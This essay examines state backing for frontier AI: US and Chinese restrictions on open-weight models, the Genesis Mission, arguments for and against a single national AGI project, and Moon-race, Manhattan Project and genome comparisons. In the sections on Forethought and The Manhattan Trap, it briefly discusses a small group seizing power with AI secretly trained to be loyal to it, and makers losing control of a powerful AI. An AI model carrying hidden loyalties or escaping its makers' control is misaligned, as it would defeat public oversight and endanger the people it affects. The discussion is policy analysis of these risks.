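States have their own reasons to encourage open-weight release. Programmers build tools and products around models they can download, and may then stay with the same model family for years. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models partly because such models could become global standards.

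### Restrictions in the United States and China

In 2026, American policymakers turned their attention to Chinese open models. The White House preferred banning particular models to a general ban, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models. OpenAI later signed the open letter, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed a general ban. These positions are compatible, since a company can oppose a general ban and still want its cheapest foreign competitors kept out of the market.

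By mid-October the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to listed organisations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a mixture of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences against distillation. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. It could stop its own agencies from using a model and order cloud companies not to host it, but it could not find every copy on a private computer.

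China could restrict its models more effectively, because it can act before publication. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state newspaper, gives the aim as protecting national security and preventing core technologies from leaving the country. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions:

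- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it had at least two trillion parameters
- it ranked among the ten best in the world

The threshold in the first condition is far above what Chinese developers seem to have used so far. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is about a tenth of that threshold. The ranking condition could cover more models, but that depends largely on which ranking the ministries choose. Neither Kimi K3 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro was in Arena's top ten for general use or web development in late November.

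The proposal is more lenient toward open release than these conditions suggest. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that the ministries have also proposed automatic licences for open-source releases. That might reduce the control to paperwork, but it would create a step at which officials could later refuse a release. Services that foreigners use through a website or app would not need a licence, so a developer could avoid the rules altogether by keeping its weights private and selling access.

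The consultation ended on 15 November, and in early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the exact scope of this duty remains unsettled.

If China stopped its developers from publishing their best models, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones would depend on who else was still willing to publish. By Raschka's count, replacing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Amazon's Ergo as the best open model would lengthen the lag from 93 days to 177. The leading closed developers would extend their lead by almost three months over everyone who relies on downloaded models, but not over Chinese developers, who would still have their own.

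## Government-backed programmes

Licensing rules like those China has proposed limit what a developer may give away. Governments can also supply developers with chips, electricity, money and customers, and some people want the US government to go further and run a national project to build human-level AI. These kinds of support affect a race very differently.

### Six kinds of support

The table runs from the lightest kind of support to the fullest. Security here means protection against the theft of models and research methods.

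| Form of backing | Number of competitors | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| chip and power policy | fewer abroad if it restricts exports | faster where chips or electricity were the limit | little change |
| public computing centres | more, mainly universities and small firms | faster, but seldom at the frontier | more sites to protect |
| procurement | favours firms that already meet official requirements | small gain from extra revenue | better if the contract demands it |
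| funding for national champions | more worldwide, often fewer at home | faster for the chosen firms | depends on the conditions attached |
| public-private consortium | unchanged | faster if members really share chips and data | more people with access |
| single state-run project | one where there were several | pooled chips help, bureaucracy hurts | strong defences, but a tempting target |

The lighter forms of government support mostly help firms that are already competing. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in incentives for chip factories, whose output any American developer can buy. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These sums are small for companies of their size, but a military customer can insist on stricter security than they would choose themselves. It can also make demands that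 a supplier dislikes. Chatham House, a British research institute, cites a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic as a warning about such close relationships.

State support could also keep a race going after investors lose patience. According to Chatham House, the largest American technology firms spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, while investors grew more sceptical about the returns. If the market fell, governments that see AI as a matter of national security might feel obliged to maintain that spending.

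Governments can ask for early access to models in return for their backing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This would let officials see models that published rankings leave out.

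### The Genesis Mission

The main American programme for AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order as published in the Federal Register, describes a race for global dominance in AI and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. But the order aims to speed up scientific research and does not mention AGI.

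Trump gave the job to the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories. The department has to connect government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models for particular sciences and automated laboratories in one secure platform. He gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them, if money was available.

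Funding has been the programme's main difficulty. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work in the 2027 budget, which Congress had not passed as of late November. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, told FedScoop that a lack of funding was limiting its impact. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If those reports are right, part of the programme's budget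 is not new funding for American research.

The Genesis Mission produced 297 projects in its first year. The US Department of Energy chose 278 of them in July. Universities lead 168 of these, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. In October the department gave a further $159 million to 12 larger projects, an average of about $13 million each. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes work on fusion, rare-earth extraction, enzymes and quantum magnets. One team hopes to cut the time it takes to design microchips for extreme cold and radiation from months to minutes, but these chips are not for training AI.

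Genesis is therefore a consortium with some public computing. It might make the United States much better at using AI in research, but it doesn't change the number of frontier developers and probably does little to speed them up. Trump invoked the Manhattan Project to convey urgency, but Genesis lacks that project's secrecy and its focus on a single product.

### A task force with a large name

The Super Intelligence Force is a committee that coordinates policy, though it sounds more like a national AGI project. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not work as an AI research laboratory. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. He had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the US armed forces, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House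 AI task* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). By mid-October, Clayton's priority was how companies report incidents in which their AI causes harm. He said that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, partly to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

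Clayton also told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". It is unclear what he thinks the United States must be first to achieve. In an order of 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but gave the new term the existing legal definition of AI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text. That definition probably covers even a program that filters junk mail. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The deadline passed in late November, and no proposal appears to be public.

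### Whether China is racing to AGI

American politicians usually justify such efforts by pointing to China. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The state also set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025.

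Whether China wants AGI is harder to establish. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe an ordinary chatbot. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption. More than 70 per cent of the relevant users should have AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

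In November 2024 Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Helberg was a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University, offered more detailed evidence of a Chinese effort to reach AGI through robots and AI that learns in the physical world. American observers could miss this effort if they counted only large language models.

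Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu argued nearly the opposite in the New York Times in August 2025, saying that Silicon Valley was preoccupied with AGI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use. Chatham House similarly distinguishes between races to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks China is better placed in the last two.

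Separating the firms from the state resolves part of the disagreement. DeepSeek says it wants AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the company's long-term aim, but on the public record Beijing's policy is mainly about adoption. State funding suggests the same, because the AI investment fund's entire capital is less than 3 per cent of what the largest American technology firms spent on infrastructure in 2025. This is good evidence against a crash programme on the scale its American advocates imagine, though not against a smaller secret one. Beijing could change its priorities quickly, since Chinese developers are within several months of the frontier and the state has considerable power over them. Its present priorities are therefore a poor guide to how it would react to an American project.

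### Smaller programmes

Other governments have mostly chosen goals short of AGI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and it later planned for up to five. The fund is meant to let European companies and researchers train very large models without depending on American or Chinese suppliers. The plan is unusually large for public computing, though it relies on private investors for much of the money.

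South Korea is funding a competition among domestic teams to build Korean foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, with a budget of about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million). It asked the teams to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models and planned to eliminate teams about every six months. In January 2026 it eliminated two, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company.

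The United Arab Emirates has energy and capital, and mainly provides a site for data centres. G42, a company with close ties to Abu Dhabi's ruling family, agreed in May 2025 to build a one-gigawatt data centre there for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The arrangement adds to the computing power of an existing leader but places some of it abroad, where the US government has less control over security.

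Chatham House expects the desire for independence from foreign suppliers to make the AI industry more multipolar. That seems plausible for military and commercial products. In frontier AI development, a few hundred million dollars is enough to keep a country's researchers in practice, but not to compete with firms that spend more than that in a week.

### The case for one national project

The first recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 report to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, argued that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. The commission wanted the government to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give these companies'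 orders its highest priority rating, which would put them ahead of other customers for scarce parts.

Despite its name, that programme would pay existing companies to work faster. It might leave three or four American developers competing with public money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described something closer to a single project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would draw the leading laboratories into a joint effort, with their best researchers working together in a secure facility.

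Aschenbrenner gave three main reasons for a government-led project. He thought private laboratories could not protect their secrets from Chinese intelligence without the government's help, so their lead would be worth very little. He also thought superintelligence would be so powerful a weapon that it needed a military chain of command and public accountability, which a start-up's board could not provide. Finally, he argued that a comfortable lead, unlike a close race, would let the United States spend some months on safety at the most dangerous stage. His security argument is the strongest, because it holds even if AGI arrives gradually. But a government could set security standards and help firms meet them without merging the firms.

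*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that a government-backed project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is around 10,000 times the amount used for GPT-4 and 2,000 times the training threshold in China's proposed export controls. The estimate assumes annual spending of about 0.8 per cent of national income, the share the Apollo programme took at its peak, or roughly $244 billion. It also assumes government help in securing more than seven gigawatts of electricity.

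The budget is the least remarkable part of that estimate, since American technology firms together spent more than $244 billion in 2025. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* compared their annual spending to a dozen Manhattan Projects. Much of the gain in computing power would come from using chips and electricity now divided among several firms for a single training run. Those chips could not serve customers or run other experiments during that run. Nobody knows whether 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power would produce human-level AI by any particular definition.

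### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison of a single project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It covers racing, security and the concentration of power, and treats racing among Western developers separately from racing between the United States and China.

A merger would reduce racing among Western developers, because only teams within the project could still race one another. In most mathematical models of crowded races, having fewer competitors is safer. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because the government could regulate several developers instead, and rivals have some incentive to examine one another's systems and compete on safety.

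Pooling all American developers' chips in a single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. A longer lead would leave more time for caution. Suppose the lead is seven months and pooling makes American research 1.5 times as fast for a year. If Chinese developers keep their present pace, the lead grows to 13 months of progress at that pace. If China pools its own chips in response and speeds up just as much, the gap stays at seven months of progress at the old pace, but the Chinese project can now cover it in under five months. Both countries would then be moving faster, with less time for safety.

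Forethought adds that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project. China might also try to hold it back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips come from. The government could waste even a longer lead for political reasons, because after merging its industry to beat China, it would find it hard to justify stopping for six months once it was ahead.

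The effect of merging projects on security is just as uncertain. If three developers have equally good models, a thief needs to steal only one. If each model has an independent 20 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A single project with the same protection would face a 20 per cent chance, and it could probably afford better protection. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world. If that drew attacks serious enough to raise the chance to 50 per cent, merging would not have reduced the risk. Forethought thinks a single project would do more to keep models away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

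Forethought bases its conclusion on the argument about power. With several developers, outside experts can recognise misconduct, and each firm has to sell its best systems or lose customers to a rival. A single project could keep its best AI to itself. Since it would also work closely with the government, a small group that controlled both could try to seize power, perhaps with AI secretly trained to be loyal to the group. Congress could require the project to license its models widely and submit to audits, but Forethought points out that a later government could abandon those rules, whereas competing firms must sell their best systems to survive.

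Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is "probably net bad", and it warns readers against being confident that centralisation would be good. This conclusion depends on two judgements that others could reasonably dispute. The first is that regulation could restrain several developers, which looks less likely than it did in 2024 because the US government has mostly relied on requests and voluntary commitments in 2026. The second is that China would respond to an American project by speeding up. If China really is more interested in adopting AI than in building AGI, an American project might prompt it to pursue AGI, which strengthens the case against one.

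### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more general objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). People who want a race to superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating in three ways.

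A rival that expected to lose its independence when the project succeeded would have good reason to attack first, so the race could cause the war that the winner hoped to avoid. An AI strong enough to defeat another great power could also do terrible damage if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. Finally, whoever commanded such a system could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

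Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to winning and races only because it fears the other will. They recommend an agreement that each side can verify. RAND's model also produces this coordination game when the danger is large enough.

The best reply is that this does not show what a country should do while it has no such agreement. In a trust dilemma, racing is still the right choice for a government that expects its rival to race. A supporter of racing can accept everything Katzke and Futerman say about the dangers and still doubt that Beijing or Washington would keep an agreement.

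One can also escape the trap by weakening the first assumption. If human-level AI brought a large advantage but not a decisive one, a rival would have much less reason to start a war over it, and staying ahead would still have some value. This is a good defence of chip factories, better security and programmes like Genesis, but it does little to justify a Manhattan Project. Spending $244 billion a year and merging an industry makes sense only if the advantage would be close to decisive, and in that case rivals would have more reason to start a war.

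### What the project would deliver

A Manhattan Project for AGI would have no equivalent of the first bomb test to show that it had succeeded. The commission's report describes AGI both as matching human abilities in all cognitive domains and as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task". Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* could place the first description at Competent and the second at Superhuman, three levels higher. A contractor could claim success and demand payment at the lower level, while an official who wanted the programme to continue could insist on the higher one.

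The same gap would cause legal problems. Sanders and Casar's bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. They call this superintelligence, though most writers would call it human-level AI. A system that met the commission's goal would be illegal under the bill, and by the more generous definitions of AGI, companies already sell such systems.

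Existing government programmes avoid having to identify human-level AI by setting other goals. The European Commission can measure its progress by counting chips. South Korea aims for 95 per cent of the performance of the leading foreign models, which it can check against a list of benchmarks, although the target rises whenever a foreign firm releases a better model. Gil and the directors of the national laboratories declined to judge Genesis by any single achievement, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. They aim to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The country spends about $1 trillion a year on research. Doubling its productivity would require growth of about 7 per cent a year, and measuring that growth would require a way to combine progress in fusion, crops and quantum computing.

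A single national project could set similar targets, such as a training run of a certain size or AI that does 90 per cent of its own research. Engineers could tell when these targets had been met, but nobody could be sure that meeting them meant the country had won anything. Without an end point, it is also hard to say when the project should give up its powers. Trump wants the legal definition of superintelligence to reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. If Congress gave a project emergency control of the industry until it reached a goal defined that way, the project could keep that control indefinitely.

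## The space race and other historical comparisons

Advocates of a national AI effort usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or the race to the Moon, each of which ended with an unmistakable event. The Human Genome Project comes up less often, but it may be a better match because a private firm and a public programme competed for the same goal. How well each comparison fits depends on whether there was a recognisable end point, who set it, how many actors took part, how far behind the runner-up finished, and what the winner gained.

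| | Recognisable end point | Who set it | Competitors | Gap between first and second | What winning brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | yes, in 1969 | the side that was behind | two | the Soviet Union never landed a crew | prestige |
| Atomic bomb | yes, in 1945 | nobody had to, because a bomb explodes or it doesn't | one large project, a few small ones | 49 months | a four-year monopoly |
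| Human genome | announced in 2000, 2003 and 2022 | the competitors | two | none, by agreement | little for the private firm |
| Human-level AI | disputed | each developer for itself | a few American firms, dozens of Chinese ones | about three months between American firms, six to eight between the countries | unknown |

### How the United States chose the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms and did little except transmit a radio signal, but Soviet engineers had designed the rocket that launched it to carry a nuclear warhead to North America. The first American attempt, in December, blew up on the launch pad. The United States reached orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. It might have been first, since in September 1956 the US Army flew a rocket that could probably have put a satellite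 in orbit if its last stage had carried fuel instead of ballast.

Losing that contest didn't end the race, because both countries moved on to the next goal. On 12 April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, in *Memorandum for Vice President*, President Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme promised dramatic results "in which we could win". He mentioned a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon and a landing, with or without a crew. On 28 April, in *Evaluation of Space Program*, Johnson (1961) answered that a lunar landing by 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union.

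The clearest explanation of that answer came a day later from Wernher von Braun, the engineer who ran NASA's rocket centre in Alabama. In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), he estimated the American chances of achieving each goal on Kennedy's list. The table compares his estimates with what happened.

| Goal | American chances, according to von Braun | First | Second |
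|---|---|---|---|
| a laboratory in orbit | not good | Soviet Union, April 1971 | United States, May 1973 |
| a radio transmitter landed gently on the Moon | sporting | Soviet Union, February 1966 | United States, June 1966 |
| a crew around the Moon | sporting | United States, December 1968 | no other country |
| a crew landed on the Moon and brought home | excellent | United States, July 1969 | no other country |

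Von Braun's reasoning depended on rocket size. The Soviet Union could already put about 14,000 pounds into orbit, whereas the American one-man capsule weighed only 3,900 pounds, so the Soviets were well ahead on anything their existing rocket could do. But landing a crew on the moon and bringing it back would take a rocket about ten times as powerful. The United States did not have one, and von Braun thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union did, so the Soviet lead would matter little for a landing. He thought the United States could land a crew in 1967 or 1968 with "an all-out crash program".

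Von Braun also thought the Soviets could win a nearer goal, sending one man around the Moon in 1962 or 1963, if they did without the emergency features that NASA required on every crewed flight. *Racing to the Precipice* describes the same trade of safety for speed.

The memos leave little doubt that the United States, which was behind, chose a Moon landing as the goal because it had lost the race to nearer ones. Kennedy approved plans that NASA's engineers had already been working on. In *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, the historian John Logsdon rejects the idea that somebody invented the landing over one weekend in May 1961. Gagarin's flight changed the plans' political prospects. Before it, most people thought a landing too expensive, according to *International Politics*, an online history from the Digital Public Library of America.

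The goal also had to impress people. Kennedy told Congress on 25 May that no other space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind", and JFK Library (2020) describes the landing as his way of mobilising a space effort that lagged behind. The United States and the Soviet Union were each first to two of von Braun's four goals, and the Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite and the first person into space. Most accounts still call the United States the winner, and Kennedy had told the world in advance that the landing was the goal that counted, which the world largely accepted.

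Apollo was expensive, at about $25 billion in the money of the time, though perhaps less so than Johnson had reason to expect. A week before von Braun wrote, another adviser had told Johnson a landing would cost about $33 billion, $10 billion more than NASA's whole projected budget for the next ten years (American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA’s Priorities* gives both figures). Three astronauts also died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967.

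### A rival that joined late

Kennedy announced the goal of landing a crew on the Moon in May 1961. The Soviet leadership did not commit to the same goal until August 1964, so for more than three years the United States was racing towards a goal that its rival had not adopted.

In September 1963, Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, and asked why the first flight there should be a matter of national competition. The offer was surprising because he had chosen the goal as one the United States could win. At a recorded meeting ten months earlier, he had told NASA's head that he was not that interested in space and that the point was to beat the Soviets. But by 1963 the cost was rising and Congress was losing patience, so sharing the expense may have looked better than it had in 1961. The Soviet Union did not accept. Kennedy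 was assassinated that November, and Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent.

Rival design bureaus in the Soviet Moon programme fought over money, and the N1 rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet government had kept the programme secret, and after Apollo 11 it claimed never to have been in the race. Some Western commentators believed this, and Soviet sources disclosed the truth only in 1989.

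Both parts of this history are relevant to the dispute over whether China is racing towards AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) points out that China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". An American sceptic in 1962 could similarly have said that Soviet plans did not show a race to the Moon. That was true until 1964, when the Soviet government changed its mind, partly because of the American programme.

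The United States and the Soviet Union also limited what the winner could gain before either had won the race. In January 1967 they signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to claim territory on the Moon or put nuclear weapons in orbit. In the terms of RAND's model, the treaty reduced A − B, the difference between coming first and coming second, without requiring either country to slow down. The race was still dangerous, and three months after the signing the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in a new spacecraft that its engineers knew had serious faults.

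### Whether AI could have a Moon landing

In *Beyond the Space Race*, a 2025 essay for the Stimson Center in Washington, the former US diplomat Max Scott thinks AI development lacks the clear finish lines of the space race. Reaching orbit and landing on the Moon "provided closure and public validation". AI development is continuous and spread over many firms, so it is harder to declare a winner, and being first may bring only a brief advantage. Since there is no agreed definition of AGI, Scott expects it to be "more of a gradual realization than a definitive milestone".

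Scott is right about AI, but he makes the space race sound tidier than it was. Space technology also developed continuously. Nothing in rocketry made a Moon landing the natural place to stop, and both countries went on to build space stations. The race had a clear end because a president chose a landing as the goal. Scott notes that American officials now want to return to the Moon before China does, so even that ending was temporary.

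Somebody could therefore announce a goal for AI, as Kennedy did for space, that is concrete enough for everyone to recognise when it has been met. An AI that runs a chip factory without human help might be such a goal. This could work if the prize were mainly prestige, because prestige depends on what an audience accepts. Building a better space station in 1971 would not have reversed the Soviet Union's loss of the race to the Moon. But if the prize is economic or military power, a rival that loses an announced contest still has strong reason to carry on, and the winner still has to worry about it. Scott's conclusion still holds, but more because of the prize than because of the technology.

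American officials changed the goal of the AI race while their country was ahead. According to Transformer, President Biden's advisers came to see the contest as one to reach AGI first, and used chip controls to slow China down. David Sacks, who followed them as White House AI adviser, instead defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling chips to China can count as progress. Anyone in AI can propose a goal that suits the products they have to sell, whereas in 1961 only the side that was behind in the space race needed a new goal.

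### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Within a week the American investor Marc Andreessen had called it AI's "Sputnik moment", and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, people were alarmed because a Chinese laboratory working under American export controls seemed to have matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, by using its computing power more efficiently.

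The comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and Sputnik fits the mood after R1's release better than it fits the facts. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, and the United States could not yet launch one. R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model and did not quite equal it. It showed that a follower could catch up cheaply, which is worse news for investors who have paid for the lead than for generals. Most Americans could only listen to Sputnik's radio signal, but DeepSeek published R1's weights, so American firms could download the model and study it.

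The political response differed too. After Sputnik, Congress created NASA and funded science teaching. After R1, Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety, which Sacks thought had held American companies back. Transformer notes that Trump signed the revocation on the day R1 came out, so the model cannot have been his reason.

In a 2018 book, Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing, had already described the victories of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the best human Go players as China's Sputnik moment. Two countries can evidently each take the other's success as proof that they are falling behind, so use of the phrase is better evidence of alarm than of who leads.

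### The Manhattan Project and the missing rival

The atomic bomb is the best historical case of a threshold, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with AGI. American scientists set off a test device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and nobody had to choose a comparison group or a pass mark to know it had worked. By contrast, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that no country gained a lasting lead in electricity or cars. The essay makes one exception, for AI that improves itself very quickly, which might turn a six-month lead into a lead of centuries overnight.

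The Manhattan Project's rival was much less clearly defined than its threshold. Many of the scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, which was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But the German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the German effort stayed small. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found strong evidence of this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat concluded that he no longer had a reason to be at Los Alamos and left, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb test, and the work continued at full speed with Japan as the target.

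The scientists also accepted a poorly understood risk. In 1942 Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) reports that some concern remained until the test itself, and attributes the decision to go ahead partly to fear of Germany. That fear explains why the United States started building a bomb, but not why it ran the test in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. By then the project's managers had found other reasons to finish it, as managers of large projects do.

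Building the first atomic bomb gave the United States a monopoly that lasted until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb with help from spies inside the American project. Bostrom thinks, in *Superintelligence*, that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage for some of that time. It never used its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, although Bertrand Russell and others favoured at least threatening to. The advantage was also smaller than it sounds, because a technology with a sharp threshold can still take years to turn into power, and in 1947 the whole American arsenal was only about a dozen bombs.

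### The genome that was finished three times

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public programme to read all three billion letters of human DNA. The United States led it, with partners in Britain and several other countries, and the work was expected to take 15 years. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, and announced that he would finish in three. He used a faster method that broke the whole genome into small pieces and used a computer to put them back in order. The public laboratories responded by bringing their own target date forward. Bostrom thinks that competition from Venter sped up the public project.

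On 26 June 2000 Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American part of the public project, joined President Clinton at the White House to announce that each side had a draft, though both drafts had many gaps. The two sides had negotiated a tie, which was possible because nobody had defined how complete a sequence had to be to count. The public project declared the genome complete in April 2003, with about 92 per cent of it sequenced. Another group of scientists published the remaining 8 per cent in 2022. Their sequence had no Y chromosome because the cells it came from did not contain one, and the Y followed in 2023.

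The human genome had three completion dates, even though its length was known and every laboratory agreed on what the letters were. This happened because the missing parts did not matter for most purposes and both sides had something to gain from an early announcement. A precise definition of human-level AI may therefore not settle when it has arrived, especially since AGI has no equivalent of a known length. The episode also suggests that the argument over AGI might end with several firms agreeing to share the credit for something that none of them has strictly finished.

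Celera had hoped to sell access to its data. But the public laboratories put new sequence online within a day, free to Celera's customers and available for Celera to use in its own assembly. Venter left the company in 2002, and it turned to developing drugs. One competitor's continuous publication had removed most of the reward for winning before anyone won, much as an open-weight release can. The comparison is limited mainly because publishing the sequence did not make the work more dangerous, as releasing a model's weights might. The only harm from rushing a genome was a worse genome.

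### How long the gaps have been

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the years in which ten countries acquired six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important, and estimates the gap between the leader and its nearest follower for each technology. The first four columns here show his figures, and the last shows how the gap changes under another reasonable definition.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap | With another definition |
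|---|---|---|---|---|
| fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months | |
| fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months | 9 months, counting the first Soviet test that used fusion at all |
| satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months | |
| human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month | 10 months, if the person has to reach orbit |
| intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months | 15 months with the Soviet Union ahead, counting successful tests instead of deployment |
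| missile with separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months | |

Bostrom admits that this makes the gaps somewhat arbitrary. The intercontinental missile is the most striking case, because which country came first depends on the definition. The size of a gap also depends on which follower is compared with the leader. China tested a fission bomb 19 years after the United States and sent a person into orbit 42 years after the Soviet Union.

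The present gap of six to eight months between American and Chinese AI is longer than three of Bostrom's six gaps and much shorter than the other three, so it is quite ordinary by that standard. But he notes that secrecy can hide a lead. Academic researchers published two of the main ideas behind modern encryption in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. Unreleased AI models can likewise hide a lead.

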